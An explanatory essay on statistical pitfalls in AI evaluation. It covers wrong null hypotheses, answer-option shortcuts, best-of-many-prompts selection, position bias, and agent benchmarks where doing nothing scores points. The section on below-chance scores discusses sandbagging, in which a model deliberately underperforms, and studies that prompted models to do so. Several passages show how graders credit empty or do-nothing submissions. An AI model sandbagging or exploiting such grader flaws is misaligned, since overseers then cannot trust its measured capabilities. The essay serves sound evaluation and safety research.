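# Testing AI evaluation results when the null hypothesis itself may be wrong

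## What a claim of "unlikely by chance" assumes

AI evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, score what it does, and draw a conclusion about what it can do or how it tends to behave. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to that conclusion. A language model that can't do chemistry will still get some multiple-choice chemistry questions right by chance, and more of them on one test than on another. Evaluators therefore often support a claim by arguing that a model that was only guessing would hardly ever score so high, so something other than guessing must explain the score.

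The null hypothesis, or null for short, is a description of how results would arise without the claimed effect. Whether the claim is about an ability, a demographic bias in a model's answers, or the presence of a certain text in its training data, someone has to specify the null in enough detail to calculate probabilities. If that description is wrong, the calculation applies to a different situation from the one being tested, even if the arithmetic is correct.

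### From a score to a p-value

Suppose a model answers 34 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and its evaluator wants to claim that it has some of the ability the questions test. The simplest null hypothesis is that the model is guessing, with a 25% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others.

The evaluator first needs a test statistic, a single number computed from the data that shows how far they are from what the null hypothesis predicts. Here the statistic is the number of correct answers, which is 34, while the null predicts 25. The evaluator then needs the reference distribution, which describes how often each value of the statistic would occur if the null were true. One could estimate it by having a guesser take the test a million times and counting how often each score came up, but here a formula gives it directly. The most common score is 25, which occurs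 only about 9% of the time, and about 70% of scores fall between 21 and 29.

The p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The words "at least" matter because any exact score is fairly improbable when a hundred others are possible. So the evaluator adds up the chances of 34, 35, 36 and so on up to 100:

$$p = \sum_{k=34}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{100-k} \approx 0.0276$$

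A guesser of this kind would score 34 or more about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.0276). Rafi and Greenland (2019), in *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science*, offer two ways to interpret such a number. One is to treat it as a percentile, like a candidate's place on an admissions test. A score of 34 is in roughly the top 3% of guessers' scores. The other is to ask how many heads in a row from a fair coin would be equally surprising, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of p. Here that is 5.2. Most people would find five heads in a row somewhat surprising but would not conclude that anyone had cheated.

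The evaluator also chooses which direction counts as "extreme". The sum above counts only high scores, which suits a claim that the model is better than a guesser. An evaluator who would have been equally interested in an unusually low score would usually double the figure to about 0.055, which is above the 0.05 threshold that many fields use for "statistical significance".

### The hypothesis and everything assumed with it

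Call the statement "the model has none of this ability" H. Nobody can compute a probability from H alone, because it does not say how often a model without the ability picks the right option. The 0.0276 needed a set of further conditions, the auxiliary assumptions, which statisticians write as A. For the 34 of 100 they include at least these:

- A model without the ability has exactly a 25% chance on each question. This holds if the test's makers put the right answer in a random position and the wrong options give nothing away.
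- Getting one question right makes no other question more or less likely to come out right.
- The model did not meet the questions and their answers in training.
- The answer key is correct, and the scoring program read every answer as the model gave it.
- The evaluator settled on 100 questions beforehand and did not stop when the score looked good.
- The evaluator ran the test once, or chose which run to report without looking at the scores.

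*To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics* (Greenland and Rafi, 2019) calls the combination of H and A the "test model", and the p-value applies to that combination. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (Rovetta, 2026) uses the same notation, A + H, and treats each combination as a small fictional world. The probabilities follow strictly within that world but need not hold outside it. Because H alone predicts nothing, "the null" here means H together with A, although many textbooks use "null hypothesis" for H alone. A null is misspecified when something in A is false.

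If H and A both hold, a score of 34 or more is improbable, so observing one suggests that H is false, some part of A is false, or both. The score could also be an accident, since (as Rovetta stresses) a small p-value is not a logical contradiction, and guessers do sometimes score 34. But the p-value does not show which part of the combination failed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) make this point central to their guide to misreadings, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They argue that a p-value tests every assumption about how the data came about, including how the researchers conducted the analysis. Unless one can be sure of everything else, it supports no specific conclusion about the hypothesis the researcher meant to test.

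*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) accompanied the American Statistical Association's first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar report that more than two dozen experts took part in the drafting, which was longer and more controversial than expected, although nothing in the result was new. The statement's first principle is that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. It explains that this incompatibility can cast doubt on "the null hypothesis or the underlying assumptions". Many summaries of the statement leave out the underlying assumptions, which may matter more than the null hypothesis in AI evaluation.

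Greenland and Rafi recommend replacing the usual wording, "if this study is valid, then the drug works", with "either the study is invalid or the drug works", so that the alternative explanation is explicit. In the example, the evaluator would write that either the model has some of the ability, or guessing on this test does not behave as assumed, or a result with a 3% chance occurred. As a caution, they cite physics researchers who reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The measurements conflicted strongly with H and A together, and the cause was defective equipment.

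False assumptions can also raise a p-value. If the scoring program fails to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format, a capable model may score 26 and appear to be guessing. A large p-value shows only that this test, with these assumptions, did not detect a discrepancy.

The amount of caution needed varies from study to study. Greenland and Rafi accept that an ordinary physics experiment, with every important condition under control, may justify taking A as given and interpreting p as a test of H. An AI evaluator has that kind of control over some items on the list above. She can shuffle the answer options herself, so she knows that the position of the right answer gives no clue. She has much less control over what was in the training data. Someone who reads only the finished report usually cannot check for unreported runs, the last item on the list.

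### Four ways a null goes wrong

The mistakes that matter for evaluation results fall under four headings.

- The expected value is wrong. If a model without the ability can rule out one silly option in some of the questions, its average is above 25, and at a guessing rate of 27% the chance of 34 or more is already 0.074.
- The spread is wrong. If the questions come in sets about the same passage, one lucky guess about the passage can carry several answers with it, so that scores far from 25 become more common even though the average stays where it was.
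- The comparison group is wrong. An evaluator who wants to show that a model understands the questions may need to compare it with a system that sees only the answer options, because beating a blind guesser does not separate the two.
- The null ignores selection among attempts. If 34 is the best of several runs or prompts, the evaluator should compare it with the best of several guessers, who will reach 34 more often than one guesser does.

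Selection is the hardest of these to see from outside, and it does not require bad faith. Wasserstein and Lazar's statement includes the principle that reporting only the analyses with certain p-values makes those p-values essentially uninterpretable. They add that the problem arises whenever the results influence the choice of what to present, even if the researcher ran few formal tests. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) calls this the "garden of forking paths". An evaluator who looks at the transcripts, decides that a certain answer format should count after all, and then runs a single test has still chosen one of several possible analyses, so the reference distribution for a single fixed analysis does not apply.

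### Why a very small p-value gives no protection

These worries apply to a p-value of one in a million as well as to borderline results like 0.03. Such a small p-value would be safe if bad luck were the only rival explanation, but the null may also be misspecified, and collecting more data does not remove that problem.

A model with none of the ability might have a true guessing rate of 27% on the test because a few of the wrong options are implausible. If the evaluator tests it against 25% and declares an effect whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, every declared effect is a false positive, a report of an effect where there is none. The evaluator believes these happen at most 5% of the time. The table gives the actual rates, computed from the same binomial model as before.

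| Questions | Lowest score that gives p ≤ 0.05 | Chance that a 25% guesser reaches it | Chance that a 27% guesser reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 274 | 4.4% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 2,572 | 5.0% | 99.8% |

With 100 questions, the two-point error in the baseline (the score that the null predicts) roughly doubles the false positive rate, which might go unnoticed. With 10,000 questions, the evaluator will almost certainly report an ability that does not exist, and the evidence for it will look strong. This guesser typically scores around 2,700, which has a p-value of about one in 400,000 against a 25% baseline.

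The standard deviation of a guesser's percentage score, which measures its typical random variation, shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. It is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 questions and about 0.43 points with 10,000. The baseline error is two points in both cases. That is less than half a standard deviation on the small test, where it is hard to distinguish from random variation, but more than four and a half standard deviations on the large test. The large test correctly detects that H and A are not both true, but the evaluator then rejects H when it is A that is false.

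Greenland and colleagues note that in a large study, very minor effects or small violations of assumptions can produce a significant result. They also see little practical difference among very small p-values when researchers don't know the assumptions with similar certainty. If there is, say, a 5% chance that the baseline is off by a few points, that possibility matters far more than whether the p-value is one in a thousand or one in a billion, even though those differ enormously under the null. Wasserstein and Lazar similarly note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. In the example, the tiny "effect" is the evaluator's mistake about guessing.

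More questions do reduce the uncertainty in the score. A reader of the 10,000-question result can see that the score is about two points above the baseline, and can ask whether anybody knows the guessing rate that precisely.

### A different mistake: reading p as the probability of the null

Using a misspecified null is easily confused with a better-known error, reading p = 0.0276 as "there is a 2.8% chance that the model was guessing". Even American Scientist's article opens with this error, explaining the p-value as "the probability that a perceived result is actually the result of random variation". Wasserstein and Lazar's statement rejects this reading in its second principle. Greenland and colleagues call it completely backwards, because the calculation assumes that chance alone was operating and so cannot give the probability that it was.

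Suppose an evaluator gives the 100-question test to 1,000 models, of which 900 are pure guessers at exactly 25% and 100 have a true accuracy of 40%. About 25 of the guessers and 91 of the able models will score 34 or more. Guessers therefore make up about 21% of the models that score this high, even though only about 3% of guessers do so. The 21% figure depends on the mix of models tested, which cannot be calculated from the null hypothesis alone.

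Every assumption in A was true in that example. The guessers guessed independently at 25%, and the evaluator reported everything. So p can be misread even when the null is correct, and someone who states the meaning of p correctly can still be using a wrong null. Correcting the misreading requires outside information about how plausible the claim was before the test, while correcting a misspecified null requires information about how models without the ability behave on the test.

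### All models are approximations

A serious objection to all this is that no null hypothesis is ever exactly right. If a false assumption were enough to discredit a p-value, every p-value would be discredited, in AI evaluation and everywhere else.

Hennig (2020) develops this view in *Frequentism-as-model*. In his account, probability models are idealisations that a researcher adopts for a time, and anyone who asks whether one is true has misunderstood it. He quotes the statistician John Tukey's remark that "almost nothing is harder than verifying a stochastic assumption". An analyst who treats observations as independent need not believe that they are, but she does judge that any dependence is irrelevant to how she wants to use the result. Others can draw on knowledge of the subject to dispute that judgement, but it is not enough to object that the data are not really independent. Hennig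 also draws on Laurie Davies, who considers a model an adequate approximation if typical data generated from it look like the real data.

Hennig acknowledges that "look like" depends on a decision by the researcher. Under a model of independent fair coin tosses, fifty zeroes, then fifty ones, then fifty zeroes is exactly as probable as any irregular-looking series of the same length, so its probability gives no reason to treat it differently. The researcher has to decide that long runs matter because they suggest a dependence that would spoil the later analysis. In the multiple-choice test, a guesser's preference for option B might not matter at all if the right answers are in random positions, but it would matter a good deal if correct answers clustered by topic.

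This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it suggests the useful question, which is how wrong the null would have to be before the conclusion changed. The answer can differ greatly between two results on the same test. For 34 correct out of 100, a guessing rate just over 26% is enough to lift the p-value above 0.05, so an error of little more than one point undoes the claim as the evaluator stated it. If the model had answered 60 correctly, the guessing rate would have to be just over 51%. Hardly anyone would believe that about a four-option test with ordinary questions, and an argument over whether the true rate is 25% or 28% would be a waste of time. (Leaked questions would still be worth worrying about, since they could easily produce a 60.)

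The reply therefore works for some results but not others. Critics also need to say in which direction an assumption fails and by roughly how much. Evaluators still need to know something about the baseline, because calling it "close enough" is a claim about the size of an error. Rovetta treats the final step as a separate judgement of whether the statistical model is acceptable for a given purpose, based on data quality, the plausibility of the assumptions and the consequences of being wrong. A baseline that is good enough for deciding which of two prompts to try next may be far too rough for announcing that an AI model has acquired a dangerous skill.

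The evaluator cannot make this judgement with another significance test either. Hennig warns that checking an assumption against the data may have little power to detect some departures from it. But with a very large data set, a check will flag departures too small to affect anything, for the reason the table shows. In both cases, someone still has to decide what size of error would matter.

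## Multiple-choice scores compared with random guessing

Reports of multiple-choice results usually include a line for "chance" at 1/k, where k is the number of options, so 25% for four options and 10% for ten. The null hypothesis is that a system without the tested ability scores 1/k on average.

A baseline of 1/k is exactly right for a guesser that picks each of the k options with equal probability on every question, even when most of the right answers are at B. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) gives a short proof. But a language model that lacks the ability being tested may not guess this way. It can use cues in the wording of the options or favour one letter, and its evaluator may have tried several prompts and kept the best result.

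### Options that give the answer away

One school science question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the options without the question. It chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and this was the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

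In a choices-only test, the model is given the answer options without the question and has to pick one. Balepur and colleagues ran this test on twelve language models from six families, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). Each model also answered the same questions in the normal way. All twelve scored well above random guessing from the options alone, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers had expected that step-by-step reasoning might raise choices-only scores further, but it did so in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It raised normal scores in at least 25.

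Much cruder methods also beat random guessing. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) ignored the question, retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each set of options, and chose the option that most of the passages resembled. This method scored 27.4%, 30.9% and 34.0% on three sets of four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25%. On a set of three-option questions, it beat random guessing by less than a point. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports 28.09% on medical questions for a rule that picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data.

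A guessing rate of 30% on a four-option test is quite plausible. Using 30% instead of 25% raises the p-value for 34 correct answers out of 100 from 0.0276 to about 0.22. More than one guesser in five would score at least that high, so the score is no longer a reason to believe the model has the ability.

One remedy is to remove the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for testing prospective appellate judges. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each question, eight times in random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. Its correct answers were heavily clustered, with 1,419 questions answered correctly all eight times, whereas guessing at 25% would be expected to produce about 0.2. Ovcharov then dropped every question that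 Haiku had answered correctly five or more times, along with nine that had too few readable answers, which left 8,128.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. Most of the weaker models scored close to 25%. This is single-author work on one country's examination, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. The guessing rate therefore depends on the model as well as the test, so a baseline measured last year on a weaker model may be much too low.

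Some tests seem to avoid the problem because of how their options are written. Ovcharov ran the same probe on LEXam, a benchmark of law exams whose options take the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question. Without the question, these options have no legal content, and the models scored at chance.

### What a choices-only score is evidence of

Balepur and colleagues argue that many researchers are too quick to treat a high choices-only score as proof of a defective benchmark. They read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on ARC, half from correct choices-only answers and half from incorrect ones, and sorted the strategies they found. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the missing question. When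 a trace contained a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Students with partial knowledge also reason from the options in exams, which requires some of the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

The traces are limited evidence because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The researchers checked that the traces usually predicted the chosen option and mentioned planted cues, but they could not rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data.

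*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit, counts a question as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the answer from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. A language model judges whether the two questions match, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of items. Removing the flagged questions from twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

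*From Small to Large* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of behaviour. It reports that the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of hidden medical questions from their four answer options, and takes this as a sign that the benchmark has lost some of its value.

Much of this disagreement seems to be about which claim the score should support. One Ukrainian question asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". A model that rejects the second because Ukraine's civil code doesn't use that phrase knows something about Ukrainian law. If the evaluator claims only that the model has some legal knowledge, its choices-only success supports that claim, and raising the baseline to exclude it would be a mistake. If she claims that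 the model can apply the law to the situation in the question, she has to show that seeing the question helped, so the right comparison is the model's own choices-only score.

A score of 34 out of 100 is very weak evidence for the second claim when the same model gets 30 without the question. The p-value of 0.22 calculated above makes this evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because it treats the guessing rate as known. A guessing rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the four-point difference between the two scores.

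Neither comparison accounts for the possibility that a model saw the test in training and may recognise the right option from memory. Ovcharov checked for this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce its wording. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost verbatim in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure, but it was no better at answering those questions blind than the others.

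### The best of several prompts

Small changes to a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, so evaluators often try several prompts and report the highest score. Yauney and Mimno therefore compare the best score from t prompts with the expected best score of t random guessers, which they call the maximum random baseline.

The p-value takes two steps. Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets x or fewer questions right, under the binomial distribution from the 34-of-100 example. One guesser scores below x with probability F(x−1). If t guessers work independently, all of them score below x with probability F(x−1) multiplied by itself t times, so at least one reaches x with probability

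$$p = 1 - F(x-1)^{t}$$

The expected best score follows from a general fact about counts: the average of a count is the sum, over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the count exceeds x. (A best score of 3 exceeds 0, 1 and 2, and so adds one to the sum three times.) The best of t guessers exceeds x unless all of them score x or less, which gives

$$E[\text{best score}] = \sum_{x=0}^{n-1} \left(1 - F(x)^{t}\right)$$

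for a test of n questions. Yauney and Mimno write the same quantity as each possible best score times its probability, divided by n to turn it into an accuracy.

Suppose the evaluator got 34 out of 100 with the best of five prompts. One guesser scores below 34 with probability 0.9724, so the probability that at least one of five independent guessers scores 34 or more is 1 − 0.9724⁵, or about 0.13. The result that looked significant at 0.0276 no longer does. The table shows how quickly this effect grows with the number of prompts, still with a guessing rate of 25%.

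| Independent attempts | Expected best score out of 100 | Chance that the best reaches 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 37 | 0.996 |

The two corrections also compound. With five attempts and a guessing rate of 30%, the chance of a 34 is about 0.71.

Yauney and Mimno tested how much this matters for few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples before the question. They ran 288 experiments, testing six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks with one, two or four examples in the prompt, and tried up to 200 choices of examples in each experiment. The best prompt beat the usual random baseline in 255 experiments, but in 56 of these (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline. The conditions favoured a large effect because the models were weak and further degraded by compression, no task had more than 200 questions,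 and the best prompt was chosen from as many as 200. When Yauney and Mimno applied the stronger baseline to three sets of results published by other teams, 3.3%, 6.0% and 9.8% of the above-chance scores did not beat it.

A model can beat the maximum random baseline by chance, because the baseline is an average. The best of five random guessers has an expected score of 30 but will exceed it about 42% of the time. An evaluator who wants to limit false positives to 5% also needs the p-value.

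However, the formula is usually too strict, because it assumes independent attempts, and five prompts for the same model on the same questions are not independent. If a new wording changes only ten of the hundred answers, the five scores will be close together, and the evaluator has far fewer chances to get lucky than the formula assumes. If all five prompts produce identical answers, the extra attempts give her no advantage, and the correct p-value is still 0.0276 rather than the corrected 0.13. If the five prompts vary about as much as two independent attempts would, the p-value is about 0.054. Whatever the dependence, it cannot exceed 0.138, which is five times the single-attempt figure. Yauney and Mimno acknowledge that dependence between classifiers makes a rigorous test difficult and leave it to future work.

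An evaluator who has kept all five sets of answers can correct for this. She shuffles the answer key across the questions, scores all five sets against the same shuffled key, and records the best score. Repeating this several thousand times gives a reference distribution for the best score that preserves the overlap between the prompts. The method doesn't correct for options whose wording hints at the right answer, because a model that uses those hints will match the true key better than a shuffled one.

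Every version of the correction also needs an accurate t, the number of times the data was used. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on few-shot prompting from a 2023 conference. Three said that they reported the best result from several prompts, and only one of these gave t. If there are enough questions, a cleaner solution is to choose the prompt on one part of the test and report its score on a separate part, which makes the single-attempt baseline correct again.

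### Favourite positions

Language models often prefer certain positions in a list of options, and the right answers may not be evenly spread over the positions either. Say a model picks position j with frequency q_j, and the key (the right answer) lies there with frequency r_j. If the model is ignorant, so that its pick has nothing to do with where the key is, it is right in position j with frequency q_j r_j. Its expected score is the sum over all positions:

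$$\text{score under ignorance} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j r_j = \frac{1}{k} + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(q_j - \frac{1}{k}\right)\left(r_j - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The second form shows when the score differs from 1/k. If either the model's picks or the keys are evenly spread across positions, the extra term is zero. If both are uneven, the score is above 1/k when the model more often picks the positions where the key is common, and below 1/k when it more often picks the others.

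Uneven answer keys are common enough to matter. In the Ukrainian examination, 28.9% of the right answers are at A and 21.5% at D. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), ten language models wrote multiple-choice questions, and for every model the positions of the right answers departed significantly from an even spread. Benchmarks with automatically generated questions will have the same unevenness if their makers don't shuffle the options.

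Ovcharov calculated each model's score under ignorance on the 8,128 filtered questions, using the answers that model gave when it saw only the options.

| Model | Favourite position | Score without the question | Expected from position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | none to speak of | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | D (42% of picks) | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A (92% of picks) | 29.2% | 28.7% |
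| Claude Haiku 4.5 | B (44% of picks) | 20.4% | 24.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, is the clearest example of how a 25% baseline can mislead. It answered A nearly every time, on a test where A is correct more often than any other letter, and scored 29.2% on almost 8,000 questions. The p-value against the 25% baseline is far below one in a trillion, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the model was using information in the options. Sonnet's letter preference lowers its score, so the same baseline understates how much information it gets from the options.

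The q_j can't come from the model's ordinary answers, because a model that knows the material will pick A more often when A is correct more often. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) send the model many prompts with no meaningful content and record which positions it chooses. This prevents the model's knowledge from affecting its choices, though it may favor different positions on hard questions than on empty prompts.

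A simpler method is to make the r_j equal by moving each right answer through every position in turn. A model that is only guessing then averages exactly 1/k, however strongly it prefers some positions. Ovcharov did this for 400 questions with the question hidden. Sonnet was right 12.2% of the time with the right answer at A and 65.0% with it at D. Its average over the four positions was about 36%, above the 25% expected from guessing, so it was also using the content of the options. Rotation may change little when the right answers are already spread almost evenly across positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, yet their ordinary scores were very close to their averages over all four positions.

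Jeong and colleagues go further and put right answers mostly in positions the model seldom picks, so that it gains less from lucky guesses. This removes inflated scores, but it also changes the baseline. Suppose a model picks the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the evaluator places right answers in inverse proportion. A model that knows none of the answers would then score about 19%. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would typically get about 192 right, and a test for scoring below 25% would give a p-value below one in 100,000.

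### Scores below chance

Some evaluators would find a score well below chance alarming. Clinical psychologists use forced-choice tests to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. The person sees a series of items and later tries to pick each one out from a pair. Someone who remembers none of the items should get about half right, so a person who gets only 35 of 100 right (p ≈ 0.002) has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. AI safety researchers have considered using this method to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to look less capable.

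The inference assumes that respondents who don't know the answers will average a score of 1/k, where k is the number of options, or at least no lower. Position preferences can violate this assumption. If a respondent with no memory of the items picks the left-hand one 80% of the time, and the correct item is on the left in 40 of 100 pairs, the respondent will average 44 correct. The chance of scoring 35 or fewer is then about 0.016, higher than under random guessing. Careful test-makers avoid this problem by putting the correct answer in each position equally often, but many AI benchmarks don't.

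Even when correct answers are balanced across positions, a model can score below chance if the wrong options are attractive. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on the filtered Ukrainian questions, well below both the 25% expected from random guessing and the 24.7% expected from its position habit. Haiku scored this low without hiding anything, because Ovcharov had removed the questions it guessed correctly, which left mostly those where it prefers a wrong option. Any benchmark that discards questions current models get right will lower those models' scores in this way to some extent. A below-chance score is good evidence of deliberate failure only if the evaluator has reason to think an honest but ignorant model would not also produce it.

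A model can also fail deliberately without scoring below chance. In a preregistered pilot study, *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three language models to underperform on ten-option questions, and none scored significantly below chance in any subject. The model whose behaviour changed most shifted its answers towards the middle of the list, regardless of where the right answer was. The study has a single author, and it tested only small models, so a more capable model might well fail differently.

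The pilot kept the options in their original order, so the model may have favoured the middle options for their content rather than their position. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options and found almost the same overall distribution of chosen positions, although the main preregistered test, which tracked individual questions, was inconclusive. Cacioli suggests monitoring for such a shift in positions as a sign of sandbagging. This use would need its own null hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured how often other high-pressure prompts cause the same shift in a model that is not sandbagging.

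## Agent benchmarks on which doing nothing earns points

Results for AI agents are usually reported without the chance baseline that accompanies most multiple-choice results, even if 1/k is the wrong value for that baseline. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a booking system, that works through a task in many steps. It is unlikely to repair a program or rebook a flight by luck, so readers tend to assume a baseline of zero. Under this unstated null, an agent without the tested ability fails every task, so every point above zero is evidence of ability.

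The assumption that an agent scores zero for doing nothing holds on some benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample report for BIRD, a benchmark on which agents write database queries, and the do-nothing agent in that report scores 0%. The assumption fails when the correct outcome is already in place before the agent starts, or when the grader gives credit for an empty submission.

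### A forbidden refund, step by step

τ-bench tests agents in customer service, with one set of airline tasks and one of retail tasks. The agent gets a written company policy, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer (played by another language model) who wants something. When the conversation ends, the scoring program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. On some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text.

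In one task that Zhu and colleagues describe, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get the money back. A competent agent handles it like this:

1. It looks up the booking.
2. It finds that the ticket is non-refundable, so the policy forbids the refund.
3. It tells the customer no and leaves the booking alone.

The correct final database is therefore the one the agent started with. The scoring program finds a match and records a pass. This task has no required text, so the program checks nothing else.

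A program that ends the conversation immediately also passes. It never opens the booking or answers the customer, but it leaves the database unchanged, so the scoring program gives both runs the same score.

Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent, which contains no language model, scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6.0% on the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. The gap widens under pass^k, a stricter measure that counts a task only if the agent passes it in all k attempts. A real agent's score falls as k grows because it sometimes fails tasks it passed before, but the do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its airline score stays at 38%.

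Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that copies the whole database into its reply. It passes a few more tasks, those where the required text is something short like "4" or a passage taken from the database, and scores 40% and 9.6%.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) reported a slightly lower floor for retail in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. An empty run passes 5 of the 115 tasks, or 4.3%, whereas 6.0% would be about seven tasks. Both papers say these tasks pass because they need no database change and no particular reply, so the two-task gap doesn't come from a difference in definition. Neither paper explains the gap, but the two teams may have used different releases of the task set.

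The later probe does show that the retail floor was still present in the code Zhang and colleagues tested. It did not cover the airline tasks, so the 38% comes only from the 2025 assessment, and Zhu and colleagues warn that later revisions of a benchmark may give different results. To interpret a recent airline score, a reader needs the floor for the benchmark version used.

### Other benchmarks with a floor

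Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its first part, task validity, is that an agent should be able to succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that a pass from the grader should mean the agent really succeeded. The third covers reporting and includes an item on giving the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

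Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Nine gave no result for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, whose makers had reported a search engine's score. On WebArena, where agents operate websites, they put the score for doing nothing at 4.4%. Some WebArena tasks have "N/A" as the right answer, and the language model that judges the replies accepts an empty one.

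An empty submission can also earn points when it is plainly wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, in which an empty, invalid submission received full marks. The agent needed no trick, because the fault was entirely in the scoring. On the τ-bench tasks where doing nothing earns points, leaving the database unchanged is at least correct. Checking that a submission is valid before scoring it can fix the problem on WildClawBench. The case is little evidence of how often this happens, since Shao and colleagues chose the 105 WildClawBench runs they audited because they looked suspicious, and only six of those showed any scoring problem.

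Zhang and colleagues found a much higher floor on their own ComtradeBench, which asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script without a language model scored 96.8. The surrounding software handled the difficult parts, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates, whichever model was used. The grader also scored the form of a submission rather than the accuracy of its records, so an empty data file with well-formatted documentation earned about 65% of the marks.

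When eight models were given those decisions and scored by comparing their submitted records with the true ones, their averages ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. A zero can understate a model's ability, just as 38% can overstate it. Llama 3.3 70B submitted an empty file in the full version of the test, although it had retrieved about 83% of the records in an easier version.

### What an airline score of 45% says

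Suppose a new agent passes 45 of every 100 airline tasks. If a program that does nothing would score 0%, the agent appears to handle nearly half of the customers correctly, but if that program would score 38%, the agent is seven percentage points better than doing nothing.

A significance test adds very little here. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on every run, so its reference distribution is a single value, and any higher score has a p-value of zero. That result rules out only that the new agent did nothing. The evaluator wants to rule out that the new agent cannot apply the policy, and agents that can't apply it may get widely different scores. The one that dumps the database gets 40%. One that grants every requested refund would fail the forbidden-refund tasks and could score well below 38%.

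Subtracting the floor seems the obvious correction. It leaves 7 points, which would be successes on the 62 tasks that inaction can't pass, a success rate of 11%. Whether this is right depends on how the 45 successes divide between the two kinds of task. Let f be the share of tasks that inaction passes, a the agent's pass rate on those tasks, and b its pass rate on the rest. Its score is

$$S = f a + (1-f)\, b$$

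With S = 0.45 and f = 0.38, many combinations of a and b fit:

| Passes among the 38 tasks that inaction passes | Passes among the other 62 | Pass rate on the other 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7 | 11% |
| 30 | 15 | 24% |
| 17 | 28 | 45% |
| 0 | 45 | 73% |

Subtraction gives the right count only in the first row, where the agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. Real agents sometimes fail these tasks by making changes they shouldn't. The GPT-4o agent with 35% must have failed at least 3 of every 38 such tasks, and subtraction would give it minus three successes on the others. In the third row, the agent is equally good at both kinds of task. Only 17 of its passes came from tasks that the do-nothing agent also passes, but subtraction removes 38.

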